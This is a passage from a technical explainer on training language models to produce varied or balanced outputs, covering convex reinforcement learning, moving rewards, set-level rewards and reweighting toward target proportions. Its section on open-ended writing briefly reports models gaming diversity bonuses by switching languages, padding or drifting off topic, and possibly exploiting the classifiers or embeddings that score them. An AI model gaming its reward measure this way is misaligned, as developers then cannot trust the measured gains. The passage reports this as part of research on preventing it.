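If the mix of senders is fixed, each possible response to the message has one score, which depends only on the message and the response. This score is a per-episode reward, and a reward model could learn to estimate it. The expected score is linear in the probabilities of the responses, so sometimes answering and sometimes refusing is never better than always giving the response with the higher score. For misuse, this is usually what a developer wants.

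The average benefit to users doesn't measure variety. If 1,000 people ask for a story about a doctor and each would be equally happy with a man or a woman, the average is the same whether all the doctors are men or half are women, because it counts only what each person gets from their own story.

A model could extend the exercise by imagining 1,000 answers as well as 1,000 senders. It might then decide to pick the doctor's gender at random, which is compatible with relying on judgment. But a reward that scores each story separately would not score the model higher for doing this.

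The exercise also covers only one message at a time. Fluent and less fluent writers who want the same thing send different messages, so imagining everyone who might send one of those messages does not show whether one group gets worse help than the other. It also does not show whether the chatbot is failing the same person it failed last month.

### Using the measurements in training

Eloundou and colleagues used the net rate of stereotypes to evaluate finished models and compare stages of training, but did not report using it as a reward. OpenAI added evaluations based on the study to its internal tests to track and reduce these biases. Its account of the Model Spec does not describe training on an aggregate measure of balance or variety. This omission is weak evidence about what developers do privately, because OpenAI states that the Spec does not fully describe its training and that different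 behaviours often require different techniques. OpenAI also mentioned new training methods for teaching the five values in its October announcement, but Newsroom America reports that the results are still to come.

Even without such a reward, developers can evaluate models repeatedly and adjust training in response to their aggregate behaviour. If a team finds that a new model's stories are too stereotyped, it can add different examples or change how it scores stories before training the next version. If the correction goes too far, the team will see this in the next evaluation and can partly reverse it. This process is slow because each correction may have to wait for another round of training, and it covers only the patterns that somebody thought to measure.

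## Can a reward that changes during training do what a fixed one cannot?

Developers can correct a model's aggregate behaviour between training runs, but a training algorithm can also do this automatically, many times within one run, by using a moving reward. Each answer still gets its own score, but the algorithm keeps recomputing the scores from the model's current behaviour. A moving reward can steer a model to an even split, which no fixed reward can single out.

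### Objectives that curve

Researchers call this field reinforcement learning with general utilities, or convex reinforcement learning. It starts from the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, we can treat the whole answer as one action, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each prompt-answer pair.

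The developer chooses a function *F* that turns the occupancy measure into a single number, and training looks for the policy with the highest *F*. If *F* multiplies each probability by a fixed score and adds up the results, it is the expected reward, and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. A general utility can also be a curved function, such as this one for the doctor stories:

*F* = −(*p* − 0.5)²

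Here *p* is again the share of stories about women, and *F* is highest at an even split. (A developer may be unsure which *F* to choose, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to a whole set of candidates.)

Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that curvature in the objective invalidates the Bellman equations, which split the value of an action into its immediate reward and the value of what follows. Methods such as Q-learning depend on that split, but methods that adjust the policy directly still work.

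The theory is strongest when *F* is concave, which means that a mixture of two policies never scores below the average of their separate scores. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a helpful property called hidden convexity. The objective may have several peaks as a function of the policy, but any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, and on such a set every local maximum of a concave *F* is also a global maximum. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that searching over occupancy measures directly is impractical when there are many states or actions, so its method adjusts the policy instead.

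### Recomputing the reward

The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Sample answers from the current model and estimate how common each kind is.
2. Calculate how much *F* would rise or fall if each kind became slightly more common. These numbers are the gradient of *F*.
3. Use them as the scores for individual answers.
4. Improve the model on these scores with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
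5. Go back to step 1.

In the doctor example, the gradient is −2 × (*p* − 0.5). If 80% of the doctors are women, a story about a woman gets 0.6 less reward than a story about a man. The difference shrinks to 0.2 at 60% and to zero at 50%. At 30%, the story about a woman gets 0.4 more.

*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves that, for a very small change to the policy, the change in the expected value of these scores equals the change in *F*. An algorithm that follows the gradient of the expected score therefore also follows the gradient of *F*, as long as it recomputes the scores when the model changes. The same sampled episodes can be used both to estimate current behaviour and to update the policy.

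A developer can add this term to a reward for quality. In the earlier example, where stories about women score 0.501 and stories about men 0.500, the share of stories about women that maximizes the reward falls from 100% to 50.05%. At that point the 0.001 advantage in quality and the 0.001 penalty for imbalance cancel out. An advantage of 0.1 would raise the share only to 55%. A small error in the reward model now causes a small imbalance instead of a collapse to one kind of story.

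A moving reward can also target a threshold. If the goal is for at least half the doctors to be women, *F* can be −(0.5 − *p*)² when *p* is below one half and 0 otherwise. The reward then favours women only while their share is below one half. Similarly, for fairness between groups of users, the scores can give more weight to whichever group is currently worse served (a later section covers such weights).

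Standard RLHF already includes a term that changes during training, the KL penalty, which in effect lowers an answer's score as the answer becomes more probable relative to the reference model. But the penalty also pulls the trained model towards the reference model, which can conflict with the developer's target. If the reference model writes about women 80% of the time and the developer keeps a KL penalty with a β of 0.1 alongside the balance term, the share of answers about women that maximises the combined objective is about 56%.

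### Why the process can overshoot

Step 4 of the loop does not specify how far to improve the model before recomputing the scores. Suppose the algorithm trains the model to the highest possible expected score each time, which researchers call a best response. If the model starts by writing about women 80% of the time, the scores are higher for men. The expected score changes linearly with the share of women, so the best response is to write only about men. The new scores are higher for women, so the next best response is to write only about women, and the model keeps alternating for ever.

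There are two standard cures, and the table compares them with the original problem. Each entry is the share of stories about women.

| Round | Best response to the latest model | Average of all models so far | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 100% | 56% | 53% |
| 5 | 0% | 47% | 51% |

The algorithm saves every model and calculates the scores from the average share across all of them. Each new model still writes only about men or only about women, but the average share stabilizes, and with 100 saved models it is 49.8%.

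To deploy this average, an operator picks one of the saved models at random for each request. If the operator instead picked one for each user and kept it, the total would still be balanced, but almost every user would read only about men or only about women, as with the model that tosses one coin and repeats the result.

**Small steps.** Here the algorithm keeps only the latest model and applies a KL penalty, with a β of 1, for moving away from the previous round's model. The last column comes from the formula for the best policy under such a penalty. In the first round, the formula multiplies the odds of a woman by exp(−0.6), which lowers them from 4 to about 2.2. Because each round's penalty is measured from the previous round's model, it slows the model down without pulling it back to where it began. A β of 0.1 would be too weak, and the share would swing between about 1% and 99%.

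### The game behind "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* proves that some convex goals cannot be expressed by any stationary reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment.) The title is still accurate because the reward it refers to is allowed to change.

Zahavy and colleagues turn the problem into a game between a policy player, which chooses how to behave, and a cost player, which chooses the scores. In the doctor example, let *s* be how much more a story about a woman earns than a story about a man. The game is then:

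payoff = *s* × (*p* − 0.5) + *s*²/4

The policy player chooses *p* to maximise the payoff, and the cost player chooses *s* to minimise it. For any *p*, the payoff is lowest when *s* = −2 × (*p* − 0.5), which is the gradient of *F* again. Substituting this *s* into the payoff gives −(*p* − 0.5)², which is *F*. So the *p* that does best against a perfect cost player also maximises *F*.

The game is in equilibrium when *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0. Both kinds of story then earn the same, so with those scores every *p* has the same expected reward. The model stays at an even split only because the scores would change if it moved. For example, if *p* rose to 0.6, *s* would become −0.2. Rock, paper, scissors works the same way. Every move does equally well against an opponent who plays all three evenly, but an opponent can exploit a player who favours one move.

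A developer therefore can't save the final scores and train a new model on them. Zahavy and colleagues make the more general point that even the cost player's best choice may not be enough to recover the best policy. The solution comes from the whole sequence of rewards, so their algorithm returns the average of the policies it produced during training.

They prove that this average approaches the best achievable *F* if both players have low regret, meaning that over time each does almost as well as it could have done with the best single choice in hindsight. With standard algorithms, the remaining gap after *K* rounds is at most proportional to 1/√*K*, so halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. If the cost player uses the gradient at the average of past policies and the policy player gives a best response, the game becomes the averaging method in the table. (In the doctor example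 it converges faster than the general guarantee.)

The same game covers imitation of a demonstrator, exploration and problems with constraints. In problems with constraints, the cost player also sets the penalty weights for violations, called Lagrange multipliers (a later section explains them). If *F* is not concave, the algorithm only gives upper and lower limits on the best achievable value.

### What researchers have proved

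The closest theoretical setting to a chatbot is a contextual bandit, in which a system sees a context, such as a user's details, takes one action and observes the result. *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking* (Do, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where each action produces several measurements and the goal is to maximize a known concave function of their averages. Its algorithm scores each action using the gradient of that function at the running average of the measurements so far. This turns the problem into an ordinary contextual bandit with one reward, so existing algorithms can solve it.

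With suitable algorithms, the gap between the best achievable value of *F* and its value at the averages actually delivered shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* interactions, so a hundred times as many interactions make the gap about ten times smaller. One application is music recommendation, where *F* is user satisfaction minus a penalty for unequal exposure of the items. The algorithm needs to track only one running average per measurement, however many users and actions there are.

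Tasks with many steps are harder, because each action affects which situations come later, and the algorithm has to estimate the occupancy measure itself. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He analysed both a full table of states and actions and an approximation built from a few chosen features. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, gave stronger guarantees for environments that a limited number of known features can describe. The table shows how the number of episodes grows with the accuracy required, where ε is the remaining error:

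| Source | How the algorithm estimates behaviour | Episodes grow like | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakat and colleagues | Full table | 1/ε² | A nearly best policy, if *F* is concave and the policy is flexible enough |
| Barakat and colleagues | Chosen features | 1/ε⁴ | A point where small changes no longer help, up to an approximation error |
| Lin and colleagues | Known features, new episodes each round | 1/ε⁴ | A nearly best mixture of policies |
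| Lin and colleagues | Known features, old episodes reused | 1/ε² | The same, plus an error from restricting the policies |

If ε is 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 and 1/ε⁴ is 100 million. The real requirements also include factors for the length of the task and the number of features, which can be large.

Lin and colleagues' guarantees also cover exploration. Their algorithm adds a bonus for actions whose consequences are uncertain, whereas most earlier work assumed that the algorithm could already evaluate every action accurately. But their assumptions fit only the simplest version of the doctor example. They prove that an even split is the only best policy in a problem with one state, two actions and an *F* that rewards entropy, which is like a model that can write only two stories. In general, they require an action's score to depend on how common that action or a small group of actions is. "Stories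 about women doctors" includes a vast number of texts, and the guarantee gets weaker as the group grows. They leave nonlinear representations, such as neural networks, to future work.

Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, allow more flexible estimates by fitting a probability model, such as a neural network, to the states the current policy visits. The estimation error then depends on the number of parameters in the model, not the number of states. They prove that if *F* is concave, the method can find a nearly optimal policy under further assumptions, including that the model closely matches the true frequencies. They tested it on learning from demonstrations, not on language models.

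### Obstacles for language models

No table can list every possible answer, but how much this matters depends on the goal. A language model can calculate the probability of any exact text, but it can't directly calculate the total probability of all stories about women doctors, so a developer has to estimate it by sampling stories and classifying them. This is manageable for one known feature. Measuring variety in general is much harder, because the developer must first decide which differences between answers count.

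A developer also has to choose the right aggregates. If *F* depends only on the overall share of women among doctors, a model can maximize it by matching the doctor's gender to the user's. Preventing this requires measuring the share separately for each group of users, which takes more samples.

#### Noisy measurements

The moving reward relies on an estimate of what the model currently produces, and a small sample can make that estimate wrong. Suppose 55% of the doctors in the model's stories are women and a training batch contains 16 doctor stories. About one batch in four will contain more men than women by chance, and the scores will then push the model in the wrong direction. This almost never happens with 1,000 stories, but few training prompts ask for a story about a doctor. Pooling stories from earlier rounds reduces the noise, but some of those stories come from older versions of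 the model, so the scores may keep correcting an imbalance that has already gone.

Rare answers are especially hard to reinforce, even with a reward that changes during training. If a kind of answer makes up 1% of the model's output, a batch of 64 answers has a 53% chance of containing none. Such a batch cannot reinforce that kind of answer, however high the reward for it.

#### One model instead of an average

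Many of the guarantees apply to an average of policies. *ReLOAD* (2023), which studies problems with constraints, warns that there is generally no reason to expect the last policy to be close to the solution, even when the average is. Saving every policy is easy for a small task, but 100 copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters would take up 14 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the operator would have to keep them all available to answer requests.

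Averaging the parameters of the saved networks doesn't solve this, because a network's answers are not a linear function of its parameters. A single language model can write about women half the time, but the averaging method doesn't produce such a model directly. The developer could train one more model to imitate the answers of all the others, which would take extra compute.

Taking small steps avoids the problem. In *Flow Density Control*, De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to large pre-trained generators of images and molecules. In each round, their method calculates a new reward from the current model, trains on it with a penalty for moving away from the previous version, and keeps only the latest model. They prove that if *F* is concave and every calculation is exact, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of rounds. For noisy calculations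 and an *F* that may not be concave, they prove only that the method approaches a point where small changes no longer help, provided the errors shrink quickly enough.

In one experiment, two rounds of training made the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce more varied pictures for the prompt "A creative bridge design", as measured on 100 images. The pictures also scored higher on an automatic measure of how well they matched the prompt. Another experiment aimed to raise the average score of the top 0.2% of generated molecules, so the score a molecule needed to be included depended on the model's other outputs. The method reached an average of 41.8 for this group, compared with 39.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, but its average over all molecules was lower (27.5 compared with 29.1).

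The method relies on calculating how the reward changes when a sample changes very slightly. Words can't change by tiny amounts the way images can, so a version for language models would need a different way to train in each round, such as an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm.

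## How can training reward a set of answers instead of one?

A moving reward needs a running estimate of how common each kind of answer is. Set reinforcement learning replaces that estimate with a few fresh samples. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives the whole set one reward, and training makes high-scoring sets more likely.

Suppose the model writes two stories about a doctor. The pair earns 1 if one doctor is a woman and the other a man, and 0 otherwise. The model writes the stories independently, so:

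expected reward = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, 0.32 when *p* is 0.8, and highest when *p* is 0.5. An even split is now the only best policy, and scoring stories one at a time could not produce this result. Even the best model earns the reward only half the time, because two independent stories often match by chance.

The rule for scoring pairs is fixed, but the average reward for a single story changes with *p*. A story about a woman earns 1 whenever its partner is about a man, so it earns 1 − *p* on average, and a story about a man earns *p*. The difference is −2 × (*p* − 0.5), which is the moving reward from the previous section. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that any set score can be rewritten as a reward for single answers, but that this reward depends on the current policy.

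Scoring a set of answers by the average of their separate scores does not change the training problem, because the expected average equals the ordinary expected reward. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) therefore reserves the term "set reinforcement learning" for scores that no fixed per-episode reward can reproduce.

### What a set score can express

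When a reward function scores *n* independent answers to one prompt as a list, the expected score is the sum, over all possible lists, of each list's score times its probability. That probability is the product of the *n* answers' separate probabilities, so the expected score is a polynomial of degree at most *n* in the outcome distribution. With a per-episode reward, *n* is 1 and the expected score is linear in that distribution.

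Conversely, every polynomial of degree at most *n* in the answer probabilities is the expected value of some score on *n* independent answers, so rewards on *n* answers can express exactly these polynomials. Suppose answers A and B have probabilities *a* and *b*. If we sample three answers and give a score of 1 when the first two are A and the third is B, and 0 otherwise, the expected score is *a*²*b*. If we instead give a score of 1 whenever the first is A and the second is B, ignoring the third, the expected score is *ab*. We can build the other polynomials by adding such scores with suitable weights. If the order of the answers should not matter, we can average the score over all orders without changing its expected value.

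Statisticians know this result from the theory of unbiased estimation. An unbiased estimator is a formula whose average over random samples equals the quantity being estimated, so a set score expresses an objective when it is an unbiased estimator of that objective. In 1946, Paul Halmos studied which quantities have such estimators, and in 1969, Peter Bickel and Erich Lehmann extended the theory to families of distributions that contain every mixture of their members.

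The result shows how many answers a goal requires:

- **Closeness to an even split**, −(*p* − 0.5)², takes two answers. So does the squared distance from any other target share (the next section covers exact targets).
- **The chance that two answers are of different kinds** also takes two. With any number of kinds, it is highest when all are equally common.
- **Entropy** contains a logarithm, so no finite set expresses it exactly.
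- **"At least half women, and beyond that I don't mind"** is impossible for every *n*. The score would have to be constant for all *p* above 0.5, and a polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere.

Larger sets can approximate the last goal. Suppose a set earns a reward of 1 if at least half its doctors are women. With ten stories, the expected reward is 0.83 when *p* is 0.6 and almost 1 when *p* is 0.9. With 100 stories, it is 0.98 when *p* is 0.6, so raising *p* further can add little reward.

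### Dividing the credit

A training algorithm has to turn the set's score into a separate update for each answer. Hamid and colleagues use a score called a polychromic objective, which multiplies the average reward of the answers by a measure of their diversity. They give every answer in the set the same signal, the set's score minus the average score of the sampled sets. Training can therefore make a failed attempt more probable if it belongs to a varied and mostly successful set. They intend this because an unusual approach may need practice before it works.

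To use each sample more efficiently, Orney and colleagues draw a larger group of answers, form smaller sets from it, and give each answer the average signal of the sets that contain it. For example, eight answers form 70 sets of four, and each answer belongs to 35 of them. Orney and colleagues prove that the resulting update is correct on average, up to a constant factor.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer credit for its marginal contribution, which is the diversity of the whole set minus the diversity of the set without that answer. It measures diversity with embeddings, and the measure falls as answers become more similar to their neighbours. The method multiplies each answer's marginal contribution by a chosen weight and adds the result to the usual signal for correctness.

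Suppose a model writes four stories, one about a woman doctor and three about men. For SetPO, let two stories have a similarity of 1 if the doctors' genders match and 0 otherwise. The credit for variety is then:

| Method | Story about a woman | Each story about a man |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal for all four | Same as the others | Same as the others |
| Average over all pairs, scoring 1 if the two differ | +0.50 | −0.17 |
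| Marginal contribution (SetPO) | +0.31 | −0.11 |

With the first method, identifying which story made this set varied requires comparing many sets. The other two methods identify the rare story from this set alone.

For a given set score, rewarding each answer for its marginal contribution gives the same average update as rewarding every answer with the full score. The score of the *other* answers does not depend on the answer receiving credit, so subtracting it changes only the amount of noise. Orney and colleagues reject marginal contributions as a departure from set reinforcement learning because the answers no longer share one signal, but this does not change the average update.

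#### Multiplying or adding

A more important difference is how a method combines correctness with diversity. If it adds them, the developer has to choose a weight. Orney and colleagues calculate that with a weight of 0.5, once a model is right more than half the time, no wrong answer can earn positive credit, however original. Multiplying them removes the need for a weight and lets original wrong answers keep earning credit.

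Multiplying the share of correct answers by diversity can reward a model for making mistakes. Suppose a model can produce only one correct method for a problem, every wrong attempt counts as a new strategy, and diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the size of the set. If the model is right with probability *q*, the expected score for sets of four is *q* − 0.75*q*². This is highest when *q* is two thirds, so the model scores best if it gets a third of its answers wrong. The problem disappears if the model can produce enough correct methods to vary its answers without making mistakes.

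### Results on reasoning problems

Hamid and colleagues tested their method on small grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions such as fetching a ball from another room, and on a puzzle about finding triangles in a network. In one fetching task, their agent succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the best alternative method. On two of the five grid tasks, an alternative did very slightly better.

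Orney and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. They compared their method, Poly-EPO, with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that gave each answer its own bonus for using a rare strategy. Another language model identified the strategies, and both diversity methods used the same classifications. By 32 attempts per problem, the original model had overtaken the models trained with either version of GRPO. The Poly-EPO model kept improving with more attempts, with gains of up to 20% in the share of problems solved. On two synthetic tasks with unlimited correct solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

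When Li and colleagues added SetPO to GRPO, it also raised the average single-answer accuracy of a model with seven billion parameters from 47.2% to 52.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. In a separate test on arithmetic puzzles, a smaller model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems, up from 351.

*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the Poly-EPO researchers, avoids measuring diversity. The model writes several attempts, reads them and produces a final answer, and the set of attempts receives the same reward as that answer. On mathematics, the trained model performed up to 15% better than one trained with GRPO when both could combine attempts in this way. The method favours variety only where it helps to find a better final answer, so it gives no extra reward for a second story that is as good as the first.

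None of these four methods was tried on open-ended writing.

### Several answers in one output

A simpler approach is to have the model write all its answers in one response, which an ordinary per-episode reward can score as a single episode. The model can then also make each answer depend on the earlier ones. For example, a model that writes two stories about doctors in one response can always make one doctor a woman and the other a man. If the two stories are sampled independently, the doctors' genders differ at most half the time.

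Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model with eight billion parameters to give three distinct answers, rewarding it with one point for each correct answer. They tested it on medical diagnosis, questions with missing information, and short Python programs, but not on creative writing. In diagnosis, where several conditions may fit the symptoms, each set contained an average of 0.79 correct answers. Three separate samples from a conventionally trained model contained an average of 0.62 and used about 76% more text.

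However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the conventionally trained model. In programming, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

In another version, the model gives a probability for each answer, so one response describes a distribution, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On diagnosis, these probabilities were close to how often the answers were correct. On the questions with missing information, the model's three probabilities tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time.

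### Dividing rewards by frequency

Inverse probability scaling gives each answer its own reward, divided by the share of answers in the set that have the same outcome. Suppose 12 of 16 stories are about men, four are about women, and each of the 16 earns a reward of 1 before scaling. A story about a man then gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and a story about a woman gets 1/0.25, or 4. Each group receives 16 points in total, whereas without scaling the stories about men would receive 12 and the stories about women 4.

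*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, in a simplified model with known probabilities, training leaves the probabilities unchanged when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. For two outcomes with rewards of 0.501 and 0.500, those probabilities are 50.05% and 49.95%, the same nearly even split as with the moving reward.

When probability is proportional to reward, though, adding a constant to every reward changes the probabilities. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 get shares of 100% and 0%, but adding 1 to both rewards changes the shares to 67% and 33%. The same addition makes no difference in ordinary reinforcement learning. Poor answers can also get a large share of the probability if there are many of them. A thousand with a reward of 0.01 each get as much in total as ten good ones with a reward of 1 each.

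The paper tested the method on reasoning problems with many valid solutions and on molecule design. In one task, the model had to find every three-dimensional structure consistent with a view from above. The method recovered 90% of them, compared with 32% for GRPO. In a stricter version of the molecule task, it found 1,580 high-scoring molecules, compared with 418 for the existing method.

For stories, someone would first have to decide which ones count as the same outcome. Otherwise, if all 16 stories have different wording, each has a frequency of 1/16, so every reward is multiplied by 16 and the relative rewards stay the same.

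### Variety from uncertainty about the reward

Another approach starts from not knowing what the user wants. Suppose half the people who ask for a doctor story would prefer a woman and half a man, but the prompt does not reveal which. The model writes two stories, and the user scores the set by the better one. The expected reward is:

½ × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + ½ × [1 − *p*²] = ½ + *p*(1 − *p*)

This reward is highest when *p* is 0.5, although the score doesn't measure variety directly. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) call this method ROSA in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*. It needs both users with different wishes and a score based on the better story. If everyone wanted a woman, scoring the better story would favour writing only about women. If users had different wishes but scored the *average* of the two stories, the reward would be ½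 for every *p*.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if several wishes are equally common and each has its own best answer, an even split among those answers is the only best policy, for any set of two or more. For unequal wishes, they give a formula for the best policy, which produces these results:

| Users who want A, B and C | Best policy with sets of two | Best policy with sets of ten |
|---|---|---|
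| 60%, 40%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% | 51%, 49%, 0% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 67%, 33%, 0% | 39%, 35%, 26% |

With sets of two, the model never gives the answer that 10% of users want, but with sets of ten, it gives that answer far more than 10% of the time. Set size therefore affects which users get the answers they want, as well as how much computing the training takes.

ROSA also avoids the perverse incentive to make mistakes, since a bad answer never improves the best one in the set. But a developer has to supply a list of possible reward functions. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used four, each of which rewarded correct mathematical answers of a different length. Ordinary training produced mostly medium-length answers, while ROSA produced all four lengths without losing accuracy. In another experiment, eight judges scored mathematical answers, and ROSA performed better than ordinary training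 even though some of the judges had the wrong solution. The remaining tests used toy problems, so the evidence does not cover creative writing.

### Open-ended writing and gamed measures

*Forty Shades of Blue*, published in September 2026, tests a method called MoDA on writing. MoDA puts a role number in the prompt ("You are role 3"), and the model answers each request under six different numbers. Each answer gets a bonus based on how far its meaning is from the *nearest* of the other five, so one eccentric answer cannot earn the bonus for the whole set.

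A model can exploit such a bonus by switching languages, padding its answers or going off topic to make them differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives the bonus only to answers above a quality threshold, which it sets for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model. It separately penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting.

When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original eight-billion-parameter model named about 18. The answers' diversity of meaning rose by 156% on a set of scientific and creative tasks, and average accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on seven general tests. The 156% figure comes from embeddings, which the training reward also used, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to score well on that kind of measure, whereas the count of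 shades is harder to inflate.

Other ways of counting variety have weaknesses too. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to exploit the language model that classifies its strategies. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax differs. In their example of diverse programs, two of the three convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, differing only in which intermediate results they store.

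### Variety across prompts

The scores described here compare answers to the same prompt. This helps when the prompt includes the user's name, because the model then has to vary the doctors in its answers to each user and cannot balance them overall by matching doctors to users.

But a model can give varied answers to every prompt and still be repetitive overall. Suppose it has six plots and uses them equally often for stories about doctors, bakers and pilots. The answers to each prompt look diverse, but someone who reads a hundred of its stories will keep seeing the same six plots.

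A developer could instead build sets from answers to different prompts, and the polynomial result would then apply to the outcome distribution over all users. General measures of diversity would help little, since a story about a baker naturally differs from one about a pilot, so the scorer would have to compare a specific feature, such as the plot.

A model trained with MoDA returns to its standard behaviour when the prompt has no role number, so ten people who each ask once may still get the same idea. An operator could add a random role number to every request, much like the coin toss described earlier.

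### Prompting and decoding

Changing how people use a model takes less compute than retraining it, and sometimes works nearly as well. Puri and colleagues also asked their conventionally trained model for three answers at once. In diagnosis, this raised the number of correct answers per set from 0.62 to 0.67, about 30% of the gain from training. It did not help in programming. On the shades of blue, prompting the model to use a random string as a source of variety produced about 16 shades, fewer than the original model produced without that prompt.

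Another option is to change decoding, the step that picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If each token's probability is a slice of a circle, ordinary sampling spins a separate pointer for each answer, and several pointers may land on the same slice. Arithmetic sampling spaces the pointers evenly and spins them together. Each answer, taken alone, has the same probability as before, but the answers are less likely to match.

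Sato (2026), in *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, noticed that words with similar meanings are often scattered around the circle, so pointers can land on both "Christmas" and "christmas". His method puts similar tokens next to each other. Reordering the vocabulary takes a few minutes per model, and generation then takes about two microseconds longer per token.

Sato tested four small models on everyday questions with many short answers, such as what people do before leaving for work. With three answers per question, evenly spaced pointers covered 2 to 4 percentage points more of the popular human answers than independent sampling. The new order accounted for at most 0.33 points of this gain.

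This kind of decoding helps most when the model's probabilities are already varied. If half the circle represents stories about women, two opposite pointers always select one story about a woman and one about a man. If only 1% of the circle represents stories about women, the pointers select such a pair just 2% of the time, almost the same as independent sampling. A user who asks for a single story doesn't benefit in either case.

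## How can a model be trained to match a target proportion?

A set-level reward for difference makes a model's answers more varied, but a developer may want a particular mix, such as equal numbers of biographies of women and men. Many models would meet that target, including a useless one that produces only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man, each half the time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore choose, from all the distributions that meet the target, the one closest to the original model, as measured by the KL divergence.

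### Reweighting the original model

A target such as 50% women is called a moment constraint, because statisticians call the average of a feature a moment. If any distribution satisfies the constraints, exactly one is closest to the original model. For a single feature, it usually has this form:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(λ × feature)

Here the feature is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and the developer calculates the number λ (lambda) from the target proportion. This operation is called exponential tilting. With several features, each has its own λ, and the exponent is the sum of each feature multiplied by its λ.

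Suppose the original model writes 20% of its biographies about women and the rest about men. The odds are 1 to 4, so an even split requires making each biography of a woman four times as probable relative to each biography of a man. Therefore exp(λ) = 4, and λ is about 1.39. The weights are then 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for women and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for men, which is half each after rescaling. Every biography of a woman gets the same factor, so the model keeps its original variety within each group.

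This is also the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with a β of 1 and a reward of 1.39 for each biography of a woman. With the penalty, a fixed reward can therefore reach a chosen target, but the right reward depends on the reference model. If the reference model wrote about women 30% of the time, the same reward would raise that share to 63%.

In the extreme case, where every biography must be about a scientist, λ grows without limit. The probability of any biography of someone else falls to zero, and the biographies of scientists keep their probabilities relative to one another. For a target strictly between 0% and 100%, λ is finite, provided that the original model sometimes writes about scientists and sometimes about other people.

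The formula defines the desired distribution but doesn't provide a model that can generate text from it. To train one, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts from the original model and make each more probable in proportion to its weight, which in this example is 4 for a woman and 1 for a man. Once the trained model is closer to the desired distribution than the original, they sample from the trained model instead and adjust the weights. The aim is to match the whole distribution, not to find its most probable text. In a test that called for very positive texts, they used a text's probability in the desired distribution as an ordinary reward, and the model produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples.

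### The biography experiments

Khalifa and colleagues tried this in 2020 on GPT-2, a small early language model that they had trained further on Wikipedia biographies. In one run they set a target for women, and in another they set targets for four professional fields at once:

| Biographies about | Original model | Target | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
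| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

Under the formula, raising women from 7.4% to 50% requires a factor of about 12.5, and the trained model achieved about 7. All five figures moved toward their targets, but the targets that required a large increase were the hardest to reach.

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, closed most of the remaining gap by discarding some of the model's texts. In the 20% example, an operator could get an even split by keeping every biography of a woman and a random quarter of those of men, which would discard 60% of the drafts. Eikema and colleagues applied a more general version to a model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained to write only about scientists, half of them women. Its output was 69% scientists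 and 27% women. These figures rose to 99.7% and 44.8% when the filter kept one draft in ten, and to 99.8% and 49.5% when it kept one in a thousand. Generating a thousand drafts per answer would hardly be practical for a chatbot company, but ten might be acceptable for some uses.

### A balance within each profession

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, start from the same problem and offer two ways to train for it. Their "reward loss" estimates λ from a large sample of the original model's texts and then uses it in the way described above, as a fixed reward with a KL penalty. Their "relax loss" never calculates λ. It adds together two penalties and makes the total as small as possible:

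loss = (actual average − target)² + weight × KL divergence from the original model

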